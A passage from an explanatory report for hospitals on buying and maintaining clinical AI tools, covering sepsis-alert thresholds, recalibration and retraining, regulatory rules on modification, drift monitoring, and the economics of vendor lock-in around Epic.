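The invented hospital would have made a similar mistake if it had relied on the card alone. After correcting the card's figures for how common sepsis is, the hospital expected 1,152 false alerts and a PPV of 20%. Its silent run found 1,632 false alerts and a PPV of 12.8%. For staff who would act only at a risk of 15% or more, the card's figures give a net benefit of 0.008, which favours the tool, but the silent run's results give −0.005.

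Cards may also contain false information. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a company that sold generative AI to hospitals, after accusing it of making false claims about its product's accuracy. A local test lets the buyer check accuracy without relying on the vendor's claims.

However, vendors can disclose things that a local test would miss. A vendor with hundreds of thousands of records can measure accuracy in small groups of patients far more precisely than one hospital can. A silent run also won't show who paid for an alert or when the vendor plans to replace the model.

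Cards also help a hospital decide which tools to test. Even at the sensitivity and specificity the vendor reports, the hypothetical sepsis alert has a PPV of 20% among the hospital's patients, so clinicians who would act only at a risk of 25% or more could reject it without running it.

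## Customisation, updates and monitoring after purchase

A test result applies to one version of a tool with one set of settings. After the purchase, the hospital adjusts those settings, the vendor releases updates, and patients and clinical habits change. Staff need to know which of these changes could alter the tool's accuracy and how to detect the effect.

### Settings the hospital can change itself

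The simplest change is to move the threshold. The hospital needs scores and outcomes from its own patients, and a product that lets customers choose the threshold. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but doesn't make the model better at ranking patients. Buyers should ask whether the product accepts more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At 18, the model caught 69.4% of sepsis cases among those admitted from the emergency department, and 19.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It would have flagged more than a third of this group, so even a well-chosen threshold can leave staff with too many alerts.

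Recalibration converts a tool's scores into risks that match what happens at the hospital. It requires past scores with known outcomes, someone who can fit a simple formula, and a way to apply the formula inside the record system. The usual formula is

logit(corrected risk) = a + b × logit(original risk),

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk, or odds of 1 to 4, and the hospital finds that the odds among its own patients are only half what the model predicts. Setting a to −0.69 and b to 1 halves the odds to 1 to 8, a risk of 11%. The hospital would also lower b if the model's high predictions were too high and its low ones too low. Recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged. It helps clinicians who read the risk itself, but a hospital that uses only the alert could get the same result by moving the threshold.

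Many products can also silence repeat alerts for the same patient. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeats for eight hours with version 2 of the Epic model, the total number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV stayed low. Silencing repeats does not help distinguish true first alerts from false ones, so they suggest adding a bedside nurse's check or a team huddle. Silencing can also suppress an alert that would have come in time, as the Tufts results showed. Before turning it on, the hospital should review which alerts from the silent run it would have suppressed.

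Customers usually customise scribes and other text-generating tools by editing templates or prompts, the written instructions that the language model follows. This takes a clinician who knows what the specialty's notes should contain, and a set of test recordings. Edits can fix a note's length, order and headings, but they cannot recover a drug name that the software misheard or a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. They can also introduce errors. For example, if a template has a heading for the abdominal examination, the model may fill it with normal findings when nobody examined the abdomen. The hospital should rerun its test recordings after every edit, including recordings from other specialties that share the template.

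### Localisation

Localisation means retraining the vendor's model on the hospital's own past records. It is the deepest change most customers can make. Hospitals can localise version 2 of the Epic sepsis model in this way.

1. Epic fixes the model's architecture, its inputs and its hyperparameters, which are the settings that control training. It first developed the model on data from three health systems.
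2. The hospital matches each input to the corresponding field in its own records. The inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. Staff also have to decide what an empty field means. Mass General Brigham took a blank entry for oxygen delivery to mean that the patient was breathing room air.
3. The hospital retrains the model on past encounters labelled with Sepsis-3. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000, from five months of 2023.
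4. The hospital tests its copy on later encounters and chooses a threshold.

Retraining can adapt the model to how common sepsis is at the hospital, how staff record data and which signs matter most in its patients. It cannot add an input that the vendor left out, speed up a slow laboratory or correct a faulty definition of sepsis. Retraining also makes scores hard to compare between hospitals, which is one reason not to copy another hospital's threshold.

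Small hospitals may not have enough data to train a model on their own patients. If sepsis was as common in Mass General Brigham's training records as in its later test, its model was trained on about 7,000 cases. The system's two small rural (critical access) hospitals together recorded 102 cases in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need more than 60 years to collect 7,000. Smaller hospitals in a system can share its copy of the model. Mass General Brigham's copy ranked patients at the two rural hospitals as well as it did across the system, with an AUROC of 0.89 both there and overall.

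Nobody has established how few cases are enough to adapt a model to a new setting. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* describes a model of people's ability to manage daily activities, which researchers built on veterans' records and then adapted to nursing-home residents in Medicare data. Adaptation recovered much of the accuracy lost in the new population, and each extra block of data helped less than the one before, but the results did not show a universal minimum.

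Retraining on very few cases can do harm. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes adapting a model to images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Without adaptation, the model's measurements differed from the hospital record by 17.06 mm on average. Retraining on two images significantly increased this error. Results improved steadily from four images upward, but no training set produced a significant gain over the original model in the 18 test patients. The hand-drawn outlines used for retraining also differed from the hospital record, by 10.44 mm, so a model that copied them perfectly would still have an error of about that size. A sepsis model that learns from poor local labels has the same problem.

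Some models may not need local retraining. *Deploying machine learning models in clinical settings* describes a model that identifies adults with type 1 diabetes who were first misdiagnosed with type 2. Researchers trained it on national data, then ran it on records from a regional network. They had to rework it because the regional data lacked the diagnosing doctor's specialty and some entries arrived late, but it then performed satisfactorily without retraining.

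It is still unclear whether local retraining improves version 2 of the sepsis model, because no published study appears to have run the original and a retrained copy on the same patients. Tufts did not retrain the model, and its patient-level AUROC was within the range at the four systems that did. That is mildly encouraging for a small independent hospital, but the patients differed. A hospital with enough data to retrain can compare the two copies by scoring the same later encounters with both, and it should do so before committing staff to retrain every new version.

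### When a change makes the hospital the manufacturer

In the United States, the FDA's rules on modifying a tool apply only if it is a medical device. The FDA distinguishes servicing, which returns a device to its manufacturer's specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. An organisation that remanufactures a device takes on duties such as registering with the agency, reporting adverse events, running a quality system and, where required, applying for clearance. The FDA's *Remanufacturing and Servicing Medical Devices* explains that the agency classifies organisations by what they do to the device, whatever they call themselves.

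HIT Consultant's *Navigating FDA's New Guidance on Medical Device Servicing* (2025) reports that a manufacturer's own general software upgrades count as servicing, while custom modifications count as remanufacturing. ArentFox Schiff's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* notes that software used only inside a health system has no general exemption, so hospitals cannot avoid the rules by keeping an altered tool in-house.

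A hospital that picks a threshold from the range in the device's instructions is using the product as the manufacturer intended. Retraining a cleared product without the manufacturer's authorisation is much riskier. That risk could apply to the continuous sepsis monitor for which Bayesian Health announced FDA clearance in May 2026 (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). Hospitals have more freedom with a score that is exempt as decision support, but they can lose the exemption by changing how they use it. For example, if a hospital turns a score shown in a patient list into an urgent alarm, the result may be a device for which nobody has sought clearance.

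The EU Medical Device Regulation places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose or modifies it in a way that could affect its compliance. A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients can qualify for lighter duties, but it has to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

The AI Act will add a separate test when its high-risk rules begin to apply, which for AI in medical devices is August 2028. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A hospital becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it

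- puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies the system and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case could apply to a hospital that licenses a general-purpose assistant and instructs it to rank emergency patients by urgency. The original provider then has to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the hospital access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so buyers should look for that clause before building on a general-purpose model.

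Retraining is a substantial change only if the vendor's original conformity assessment did not foresee it. AI Law Decoded's *Provider vs. Deployer Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a bank that trains a lending model on its own historical data. The bank probably remains an ordinary user if the vendor specified what kind of data customers would use and assessed how retraining would affect performance. A hospital that localises a model under the vendor's procedure would be in the same position.

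Other cases are less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that a customer can change a system's risks by lowering a cut-off in the vendor's settings screen, without changing the code or the training data. The EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, it is safest to ask the vendor which changes its assessment covers and make only those.

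### Changes the vendor makes

A hospital cannot carry its old alert threshold over to a new version of a model. Michigan used a threshold of 6 with version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, but needed 14 with version 2 to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Keeping the threshold at 6 would have produced many more alerts.

The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied switched their alerts to version 2 and kept version 1 running silently for comparison. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Another hospital could instead run the new version silently while the old one still alerts staff. This only works if the vendor keeps the old version available. Epic did, so hospitals could choose when to switch, but many were still using the less accurate version 1 more than two years after version 2 came out.

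Scribe vendors may have less control over when their product changes. The company that makes the underlying language model can retire it, and the scribe vendor then has to move every customer to another model. The notes may change even though the product's name and screens stay the same.

Updating one tool can also affect how well another works. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one product scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its deterioration alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its score on more recent patients, which improves accuracy for the elderly. The ward alarm now receives risk classes that its own vendor never tested it with, and may become less accurate. This can happen without either vendor breaking a rule, so the hospital has to keep its own record of which tools use another tool's output.

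The FDA can approve some medical device updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer submits the plan with its application for clearance or approval. The plan sets out the future changes and the steps for data, training, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and release. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

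Such a plan lets patients benefit from routine improvements sooner, and a hospital that reads it can learn what is likely to change. It does not cover how an update will affect that hospital's threshold or workload. An update can pass every test in the plan and still raise more false alarms on a ward whose patients differ from the manufacturer's test group. Tools that never went through FDA review have no such plan, so their customers rely on whatever notice the vendor chooses or has agreed to give.

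### When to test again

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an implicit expiry date. A yearly check is a sensible minimum, but some events should prompt a retest straight away.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or newly retrained copy | Silent run, with a new choice of threshold |
| New language model behind a scribe | All test consultations, several times each |
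| Record-system upgrade, or new laboratory equipment or units | Comparison of the inputs before and after, then alerts per day |
| New patient group, such as after a merger or the opening of a cancer ward | Accuracy and alerts within that group |
| New treatment protocol | Check of the outcome labels and of whether alerts still come before treatment |
| Update to another tool that feeds this one | Accuracy and alerts per day |
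| Hospital's own change to a threshold, silencing rule or template | Expected workload, or the test consultations |

Input checks matter even when staff have mapped the data carefully. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that some inputs had a different distribution once the model went live, even though each field in past records had been matched to its live equivalent.

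### What to log and how to detect drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a tool's data or performance. To investigate it, a hospital needs a record of every prediction, including

- the time, the patient's encounter and the version of the model;
- the inputs as they stood at that moment, and the score;
- the threshold in force, and whether staff saw the alert or a rule silenced it;
- who responded, what they did and when;
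- the patient's outcome, once known.

For an AI scribe, the equivalent records are the draft, the signed note, and the versions of the template and language model. Hospitals should check that the vendor lets them export these records, because a dashboard of monthly averages is not enough to trace an error.

Staff reports can reveal problems that don't show up in statistics. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident-reporting systems and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output. A review by El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was easier to act on when there was a clear process for correcting problems. That process needs to include someone with the authority to switch the tool off.

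The quickest warning signs, such as a sudden rise in missing laboratory values or a jump in alerts per day, do not depend on outcomes and can appear within hours of a faulty upgrade. Control charts, which plot a measure over time with limits for normal variation, help separate real changes from chance. The invented hospital has about 131 sepsis alerts a week. If only chance affected the count, almost every week would fall between about 97 and 165, three standard deviations either side. A week with 80 alerts would need investigation, since a laboratory feed might have failed. Real counts also vary with the seasons, so the hospital should set its limits from its own past weeks.

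Accuracy takes time to measure, especially when the outcome is months away. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. It also warns that engineers developed control charts for factories, where data are much more uniform than in hospitals.

### Why an effective alert can look inaccurate

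A more basic difficulty is that an alert can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a woman of 70 arrives with a fever at 10:00. The sepsis tool raises an alert at 11:00, a nurse assesses her, and she receives antibiotics and fluids by 11:40. Without the alert, her doctor would have started treatment in the afternoon, after her blood pressure had dropped and her kidneys had begun to fail, and she would have met the Sepsis-3 criteria at 15:00. With early treatment, her organs keep working and she goes home two days later. Because Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction, the hospital records the alert as a false alarm.

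Enough patients like her can make a good tool look poor. The table starts from the invented hospital's silent run, which had 240 true alerts, 1,632 false alerts and 160 missed cases. It shows what happens if alerts then prevent sepsis in some of the 240 patients, with the model's scores the same in every row.

| Cases prevented | Recorded true alerts | Recorded false alerts | Measured PPV | Measured sensitivity |
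|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 1,632 | 12.8% | 60% |
| 60 | 180 | 1,692 | 9.6% | 53% |
| 120 | 120 | 1,752 | 6.4% | 43% |

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a tool whose alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured PPV then fell about 65% below its true value, and measured sensitivity about 40% below, although the model had not changed. A committee that saw only those two measures might switch off the tool just as it was helping most.

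Alerts can also distort the accuracy figures in the other direction, because the cultures and antibiotics they prompt count towards the Sepsis-3 criteria. A hospital cannot tell from these figures alone which effect is larger.

Steady accuracy does not prove that a model benefits patients either. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die and doctors withhold an aggressive treatment in response, the prediction counts as correct when the patient dies, even if the treatment would have worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them accurately by risk, and that a fall in AUROC after launch is sometimes a sign that the model is helping.

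If the tool affects care only through its alerts, it changes nothing for patients it does not flag. The share of those patients who develop sepsis therefore remains a fair measure, and a more reliable one than the other statistics. At the invented hospital, 160 of 8,128 unflagged patients (2.0%) develop sepsis in every row of the table. A sustained rise would suggest that the tool was missing more cases or that sepsis had become more common.

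The hospital can measure the rest by hiding the alerts for a random sample of patients, as MetroHealth did in its trial. This gives an unbiased answer, but Ansari and colleagues warn that it becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the tool, because patients without alerts may receive worse care. The best time to do this is therefore at launch or when a new version arrives.

Organisations can also track patient outcomes. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey system, connected Epic's Deterioration Index to automatic notifications for its rapid response teams, and Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported an 18% reduction in mortality. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the finding as an association and notes that the teams' activations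 rose. The result is encouraging for the programme as a whole, but mortality is a poor guide to whether the index itself is becoming less accurate, since deaths may fail to fall for other reasons, such as staff ignoring accurate alerts.

Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction:

true PPV = measured PPV − E / (share of patients flagged),

where E is the change in the share of all patients who develop the condition that results from using the tool. To estimate E, the hospital needs to know how many more patients receive treatment since launch and how well the treatment works. Suppose the invented hospital now treats 300 more patients in 10,000, and early treatment prevents sepsis in a fifth of them. That is 60 cases, so E is −0.006. The tool flags 18.72% of patients, and the corrected PPV is 0.096 + 0.006/0.1872, or 12.8%, which matches the silent run.

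The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital assumed that treatment prevented sepsis in a tenth of those patients, the result would be 11.2%. The method has so far worked in simulations, and it applies only to tools that make a single prediction per patient, so it cannot yet be used for a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

The same distortion affects retraining. If a hospital retrains a model on records from a period when alerts were active, many patients whom early treatment saved will appear in the data as never having had sepsis. The new copy may learn to give similar patients lower scores, and staff would stop receiving the alerts that had helped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, but these need randomised trials or careful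 adjustment for why doctors treated some patients and not others. Until vendors offer such models, a hospital can at least keep its pre-launch records and test each retrained copy on those records as well as on recent patients.

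## Dependence on a single vendor

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a vendor would cost so much that the buyer stays even though a better or cheaper product exists. The thresholds, templates and retrained models that fit a tool to one hospital make the tool harder to replace, because the hospital can take few of them to another vendor. Lock-in usually comes from several moderate costs, most of which a hospital can estimate before it buys.

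### What it costs to leave

Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 a year for an AI scribe that 500 clinicians use, and wants to replace it. The one-off costs below are invented.

| Cost of replacing the scribe | Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the new tool to the record system | 600 hours at $100 | $60,000 |
| Testing it | 500 hours at $100 | $50,000 |
| Training staff | 500 people for two hours at $70 | $70,000 |
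| Security and contract review | 250 hours at $100 | $25,000 |
| Paying for both tools during the changeover | Six weeks of the old licence | $35,000 |
| Total | | $240,000 |

The cost of switching AI scribes depends partly on who makes the new one. A scribe has to read the patient's history, open inside the chart and file its note in the right place. The EHR company's own scribe already has these connections, while an outside firm has to build them. Switching from an outside vendor to the EHR company is therefore cheaper than switching the other way.

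The EHR company also controls the interfaces that outside tools use, and it may sell a competing product. Its fees and limits matter most for tools that constantly need fresh data. An outside sepsis model that scored 500 inpatients every 15 minutes would run 48,000 times a day. At ten data requests per run, it would make 480,000 requests a day, and a small charge for each could make an accurate tool unaffordable.

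Bundling adds a cost that the table does not show. Wachter, in *Damn it, they're good*, reports that Epic's newer pricing lets some customers buy several AI tools for a single price. A hospital that already pays for a bundle that includes a scribe saves nothing by dropping that scribe. An outside scribe at $300,000 a year then has to be worth $300,000 a year more than the bundled one, even if the two would cost the same when sold separately.

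Changing staff habits also takes more than two hours of training. Clinicians learn where their AI scribe tends to go wrong, and because different scribes miss different facts, they have to learn the new one's errors when they switch.

Some local settings are easier than others to move to another vendor's product. Staff can copy a template or prompt as text, although another language model may respond to it differently. An alert threshold has no meaning on another product's scale, and a model that the hospital retrained on its own patients' data normally stays with the vendor.

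A hospital that compares its current alert with a possible replacement can underrate the current one, because the sepsis cases it helped prevent no longer appear in the records as sepsis. When alerts prevented 60 of the invented hospital's 400 sepsis cases, the tool's measured sensitivity fell from 60% to 53%. A rival that also catches 60% of cases, and whose misses are unrelated to the first tool's, would have flagged 204 of the remaining 340, which is still 60%. The rival would look seven points better even though the two tools are equally good. The hospital can avoid this error by comparing them on records from before the first alert went live.

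### How much more the vendor can charge

If a rival sells an equally good scribe for the same $300,000 a year, three years with the rival cost $900,000 in fees plus $240,000 to switch, or $1.14 million. Three years with the present vendor cost the same at $380,000 a year. The vendor can therefore charge up to $80,000 a year more than its rival before leaving pays. In general,

largest yearly premium = switching cost / years of expected use.

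| Change to the example | Largest yearly premium |
|---|---|
| None | $80,000 |
| The hospital plans only one year ahead | $240,000 |
| The hospital plans five years ahead | $48,000 |
| The rival pays half the switching cost | $40,000 |
| The rival's tool is worth $50,000 a year more to the hospital | $30,000 |
| The hospital discounts later payments by 5% a year | About $88,000 |

The planning period matters a lot for AI tools, because a hospital that expects a better product next year has little reason to spend $240,000 on moving to this year's. The vendor can also benefit without raising its price by letting its product fall behind, since the hospital will stay as long as the gap is worth less than $80,000 a year.

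An $80,000 gap is not large for a tool that many people use. Spread over 500 clinicians, it is $160 each, or about two and a quarter hours a year at $70 an hour. A scribe that saved each clinician three more minutes a week would cover the gap, provided the hospital can put those minutes to use.

Lock-in may not raise the total price a buyer pays if vendors compete hard for the first contract. If the steady price would be $300,000 a year, a vendor that expects to charge $380,000 in years four to six can afford to charge $220,000 in the first three. The hospital pays $1.8 million over six years either way. The economist Paul Klemperer and others have studied this pattern of early bargains and later price rises. The danger is that a hospital will budget only for the early price.

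This protection is weaker when the EHR company adds an AI tool to a record system the hospital already has, because the hospital is already its customer. A hospital can rarely make a realistic threat to change its record system over the price of an AI scribe, because the change costs so much. According to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*, the state of Texas, in a lawsuit, puts the Memorial Hermann health system's cost of implementing Epic at $500 million.

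### EHR companies' own AI

Epic at first left note-writing to other firms. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and advises three companies that may compete with Epic, says Epic formed partnerships with Abridge and with Microsoft's DAX, and invested in Abridge. In 2025 Epic announced its own AI scribe. Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* reported its release on 4 February 2026 as AI Charting, a built-in feature that listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders for the clinician.

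Epic has since expanded its AI tools. In July a Florida hospital extended Epic's ambient tool to inpatient nurses (Pennic, 2026, *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*). In August Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use a new Epic tool that draws on the patient's record for outpatient visits (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). Wachter says Epic has more than 100 AI tools and that over 85% of its customers use at least one.

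Wachter writes that Epic typically announces products at its summer user meeting, 6 to 12 months before they go on sale, and that this leads many hospitals to put off buying from other vendors. In HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026), the chief executive of HURC, a revenue-cycle company, similarly said that hospitals judge other vendors differently if Epic can do the job or plans to do it soon.

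Abridge, the largest independent scribe company, has kept growing so far. In August 2026 it had more than 300 health systems as customers (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*). It has also added decision support, claims and nursing tools, partly because a company that only writes notes is easy to replace with a built-in feature. In September it won a place on a Department of Veterans Affairs contract worth up to $775.7 million in total (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). The department runs two record systems, so a scribe that works in both is attractive there.

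These figures do not show how much harm Epic's entry has done, because many of Abridge's customers probably signed before February 2026 and the effect on them will be clear only when they renew. Smaller vendors may also be doing worse. Two software firms, Qventus and LeanTaaS, survived earlier competition from Epic by adding new functions. Epic had released a module for scheduling operating theatres, which both firms' products already covered. Kienan O'Brien, a director at the venture firm Redesign Health, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights Narrowing Window for Competing With Epic* that the release changed how hospital IT chiefs approached their contracts with the two firms.

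### What buyers say

Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026) reports a survey of 112 senior executives at health systems that use Epic, conducted between October 2025 and March 2026. O'Brien's firm, which backs health start-ups, paid for the survey. 71% of the executives called their organisation "Epic-first", meaning that it uses Epic's product whenever possible. The other 29% compared Epic and outside vendors equally, and none preferred outside vendors. 80% expected Epic to become more of a priority over the next three to five years, while 6% expected to move towards other vendors.

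The executives also expected more from outside vendors than from Epic. Almost half (49%) wanted them to show a significantly higher return than Epic's product, 29% wanted a somewhat higher one, and 18% applied the same standard to both. Their reasons for choosing Epic included the trouble of deploying another vendor (50%), the view that Epic's product was good enough (48%), and cost (47%).

Redesign Health wants founders and investors to read its report, so it benefits from both a dramatic headline and signs that start-ups can still succeed. More than half of the survey's respondents worked at for-profit systems, although only about a quarter of US community hospitals are for-profit. Non-profit systems in the survey spent a larger share of their budget on Epic (61%, against 54%), so a more typical sample might have leaned further towards Epic. The more hopeful answers deserve less weight,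 because the 64% who said they would probably buy from a start-up with three or fewer customers did not have to act on that answer.

Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026) reported a Qventus survey in which only 22% of just over 60 senior IT leaders would wait 18 months for a feature from their EHR vendor, down from 52% in 2025. Qventus has an interest in this result because it sells operating-theatre software that hospitals could buy instead of waiting for Epic. The survey's alternative to waiting was an outside product in three months with a guaranteed return. Few vendors guarantee a return, and even on those terms 38% answered that it depended. The 22% who would wait amount to about 13 people. The fall from 52% is still large enough to suggest some real impatience, if Qventus asked the same question of similar people in both years.

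The two surveys are compatible, since a hospital can prefer Epic's product when one exists but refuse to wait a year and a half for Epic to release one.

### The case for one vendor

People who favour buying from the EHR company usually concede that its tools may not be the best. Wachter quotes an administrator at a large health system who would choose an Epic tool rated B over an outside tool rated A-minus. The reasons he reports are easy integration, an existing relationship, confidence that Epic will still be in business in five years, and avoiding dozens of sales pitches.

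Buyers who stay with one vendor avoid considerable work. In the Qventus survey, 66% of the IT leaders said that limited IT resources made it hard to manage several AI vendors. About half spent between 11% and 25% of their department's capacity on managing vendors and connecting their products, and 17% spent more than that. Every extra company that receives patient data also needs its own security review and gives attackers another target. O'Brien, whose firm would gain if hospitals bought more from start-ups, says that outside clinical tools were often better than Epic's in the past, but not by enough to justify another vendor and another screen.

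Wachter argues that Epic's dominance is likely to reduce investment in new tools, and that "good enough" is a riskier standard in medicine than in office software. Hospitals also take a risk when they depend on one supplier for many functions. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processed a large share of American medical claims, delayed payments to hospitals across the country for weeks.

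The most serious problem is that buyers can trust the vendor instead of testing the tool. Hundreds of hospitals were using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers published a test of it. Skipping local validation because a tool came with the record system is a risk, though the buyer will count the saving as an advantage of having one vendor.

The argument for a single vendor is stronger for some tools than for others. A deterioration score uses data already in the record and has to appear where nurses chart, so the EHR company has a natural advantage. Image readers depend on scans, which Epic does not interpret, and scribes depend mainly on audio. Redesign Health's executives rated outside vendors' chances highest in imaging, at 3.52 out of 5. Decision support was near the bottom, where the lowest score was 3.16. The ranking makes sense, but the differences are small.

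### When a small vendor fails or changes hands

It is worth paying more for a vendor that is likely to survive. Olive AI, an Ohio company that automated hospitals' billing and insurance paperwork, raised about $900 million, and investors valued it at $4 billion in 2021. In October 2023 it sold its remaining businesses to two other companies and closed, so its customers had to accept a new supplier or find another.

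Babylon Health, a British company known for an AI symptom checker and online consultations, was valued at about $4.2 billion when it listed in New York in 2021. In 2022 it ended a ten-year partnership with the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust after about two years. It collapsed in August 2023. Its American business closed, while eMed bought its British business and kept its NHS general practice running. What happened to patients and hospitals therefore depended on whether someone wanted to buy the part of the company they relied on.

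A large valuation did not protect either company's customers, but a rough calculation suggests that a hospital can overestimate the risk of a vendor failing. Suppose a small vendor has a 10% chance of failing each year, and switching to another tool would cost $240,000. Over three years the chance of failure is 27%, so the expected cost is about $65,000, or $22,000 a year. A hurried switch might cost twice as much, or $43,000 a year. A somewhat better or cheaper tool can make up for either figure. However, the calculation leaves out what happens to patients while a tool is unavailable, which matters for an alert that staff rely on overnight.

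A vendor that stays in business can still be sold to owners with other plans. Microsoft acquired DAX when it bought the speech-recognition company Nuance in 2022, and that year IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. The president of Commure, a health-technology company, told Axios that it had made more than ten acquisitions, including scribe software. EHR businesses can be sold too. Axios reported that analysts at TD Cowen thought Oracle might sell its EHR business, formerly Cerner, which it bought for $28.3 billion in 2022, to help pay for data centres. A buyer that chooses its EHR company for stability should ask how committed the company is to the product it is buying.

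### Information blocking

American law limits how far an EHR company can use its control of data to keep rivals out. The 21st Century Cures Act prohibits "information blocking", which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. It applies to developers of certified health software, networks that exchange records, and healthcare providers. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can fine developers and networks up to $1 million per violation, while providers can lose Medicare income.

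One exception in ONC's regulations allows an EHR company to refuse an outside company that wants to change data in the record, as an AI scribe does when it files a note. The exception does not apply when a healthcare provider makes the request to a company that handles patient data on the provider's behalf, as an EHR company normally does. A hospital that wants an outside tool to write to its record should therefore make the request itself, in writing.

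The HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 would have removed this exception and stated that "access" and "use" include automated access by AI systems. The final rule of October 2026 did neither. It changed Parts 170 and 172 of the federal health regulations but left Part 171, which contains the information-blocking rules, unchanged. ONC has deferred the proposed changes to Part 171. The EHR Association, whose members would have had to open their systems further, thanked ONC for taking their concerns seriously.

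Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reported that fewer of these networks were encountering information blocking, though ONC said that some companies might still be doing it frequently. The networks mostly move records between providers, so their experience shows little about whether a rival AI scribe can work inside the chart. The information-blocking law protects only information, so it gives a hospital no right to a vendor's model or its settings. It also does not cover most independent AI vendors, which sell no certified software.

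### Antitrust cases against Epic

Several claimants accuse Epic of using its record system to suppress competition, which Epic denies.

| Case | Began | Main allegation | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle Health v. Epic | 2024 | Epic obstructed a rival that supplies records to insurers | Four of nine claims continue |
| CureIS v. Epic | May 2025 | Epic restricted data and interfered with a rival's customers | Pending in July 2026 |
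| Texas v. Epic | December 2025 | Epic denied data to rivals and penalised customers who switched | Pending in July 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Reported in August 2026 | None yet; it concerns how Epic grants or withholds data | No charges |

The Texas case comes closest to lock-in as a hospital would experience it. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, summarises the complaint as alleging that Epic charges customers penalty fees to stop them moving to competing applications. Epic says that its products work with outside systems and that its customers control access to the records (Godoy, 2026, *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say*). PYMNTS reports Epic's figure of 725 million record exchanges a month, more than half of them with non-Epic systems. That is good evidence that records move between providers, but it does not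 show whether Epic charges fees for using rival applications.

CureIS (2025), which sells software mainly to health insurers, alleges an "Epic-first Policy" that requires Epic's customers to use Epic's version of a product wherever one exists. The executives in Redesign Health's survey described being Epic-first as their own choice. If CureIS proves its claim, some of that preference may be less voluntary than it looks.

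The Particle case has advanced furthest. In September 2025 a federal judge allowed three monopolisation claims and one claim of interference with contracts to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit*, 2025). The judge limited the first exchange of evidence to how the market should be defined (Fierce Healthcare, *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*). That market is for software that insurers use, so even a win for Particle might do little for a hospital that wants to run another company's sepsis alert. PYMNTS notes that the FTC's inquiry may end without charges. A hospital that signs a contract now cannot count on a court or regulator to make leaving easier.

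### Switching rules in the EU

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch provider. The old provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. The provider may charge the customer what the switch costs it until 12 January 2027, after which switching must be free.

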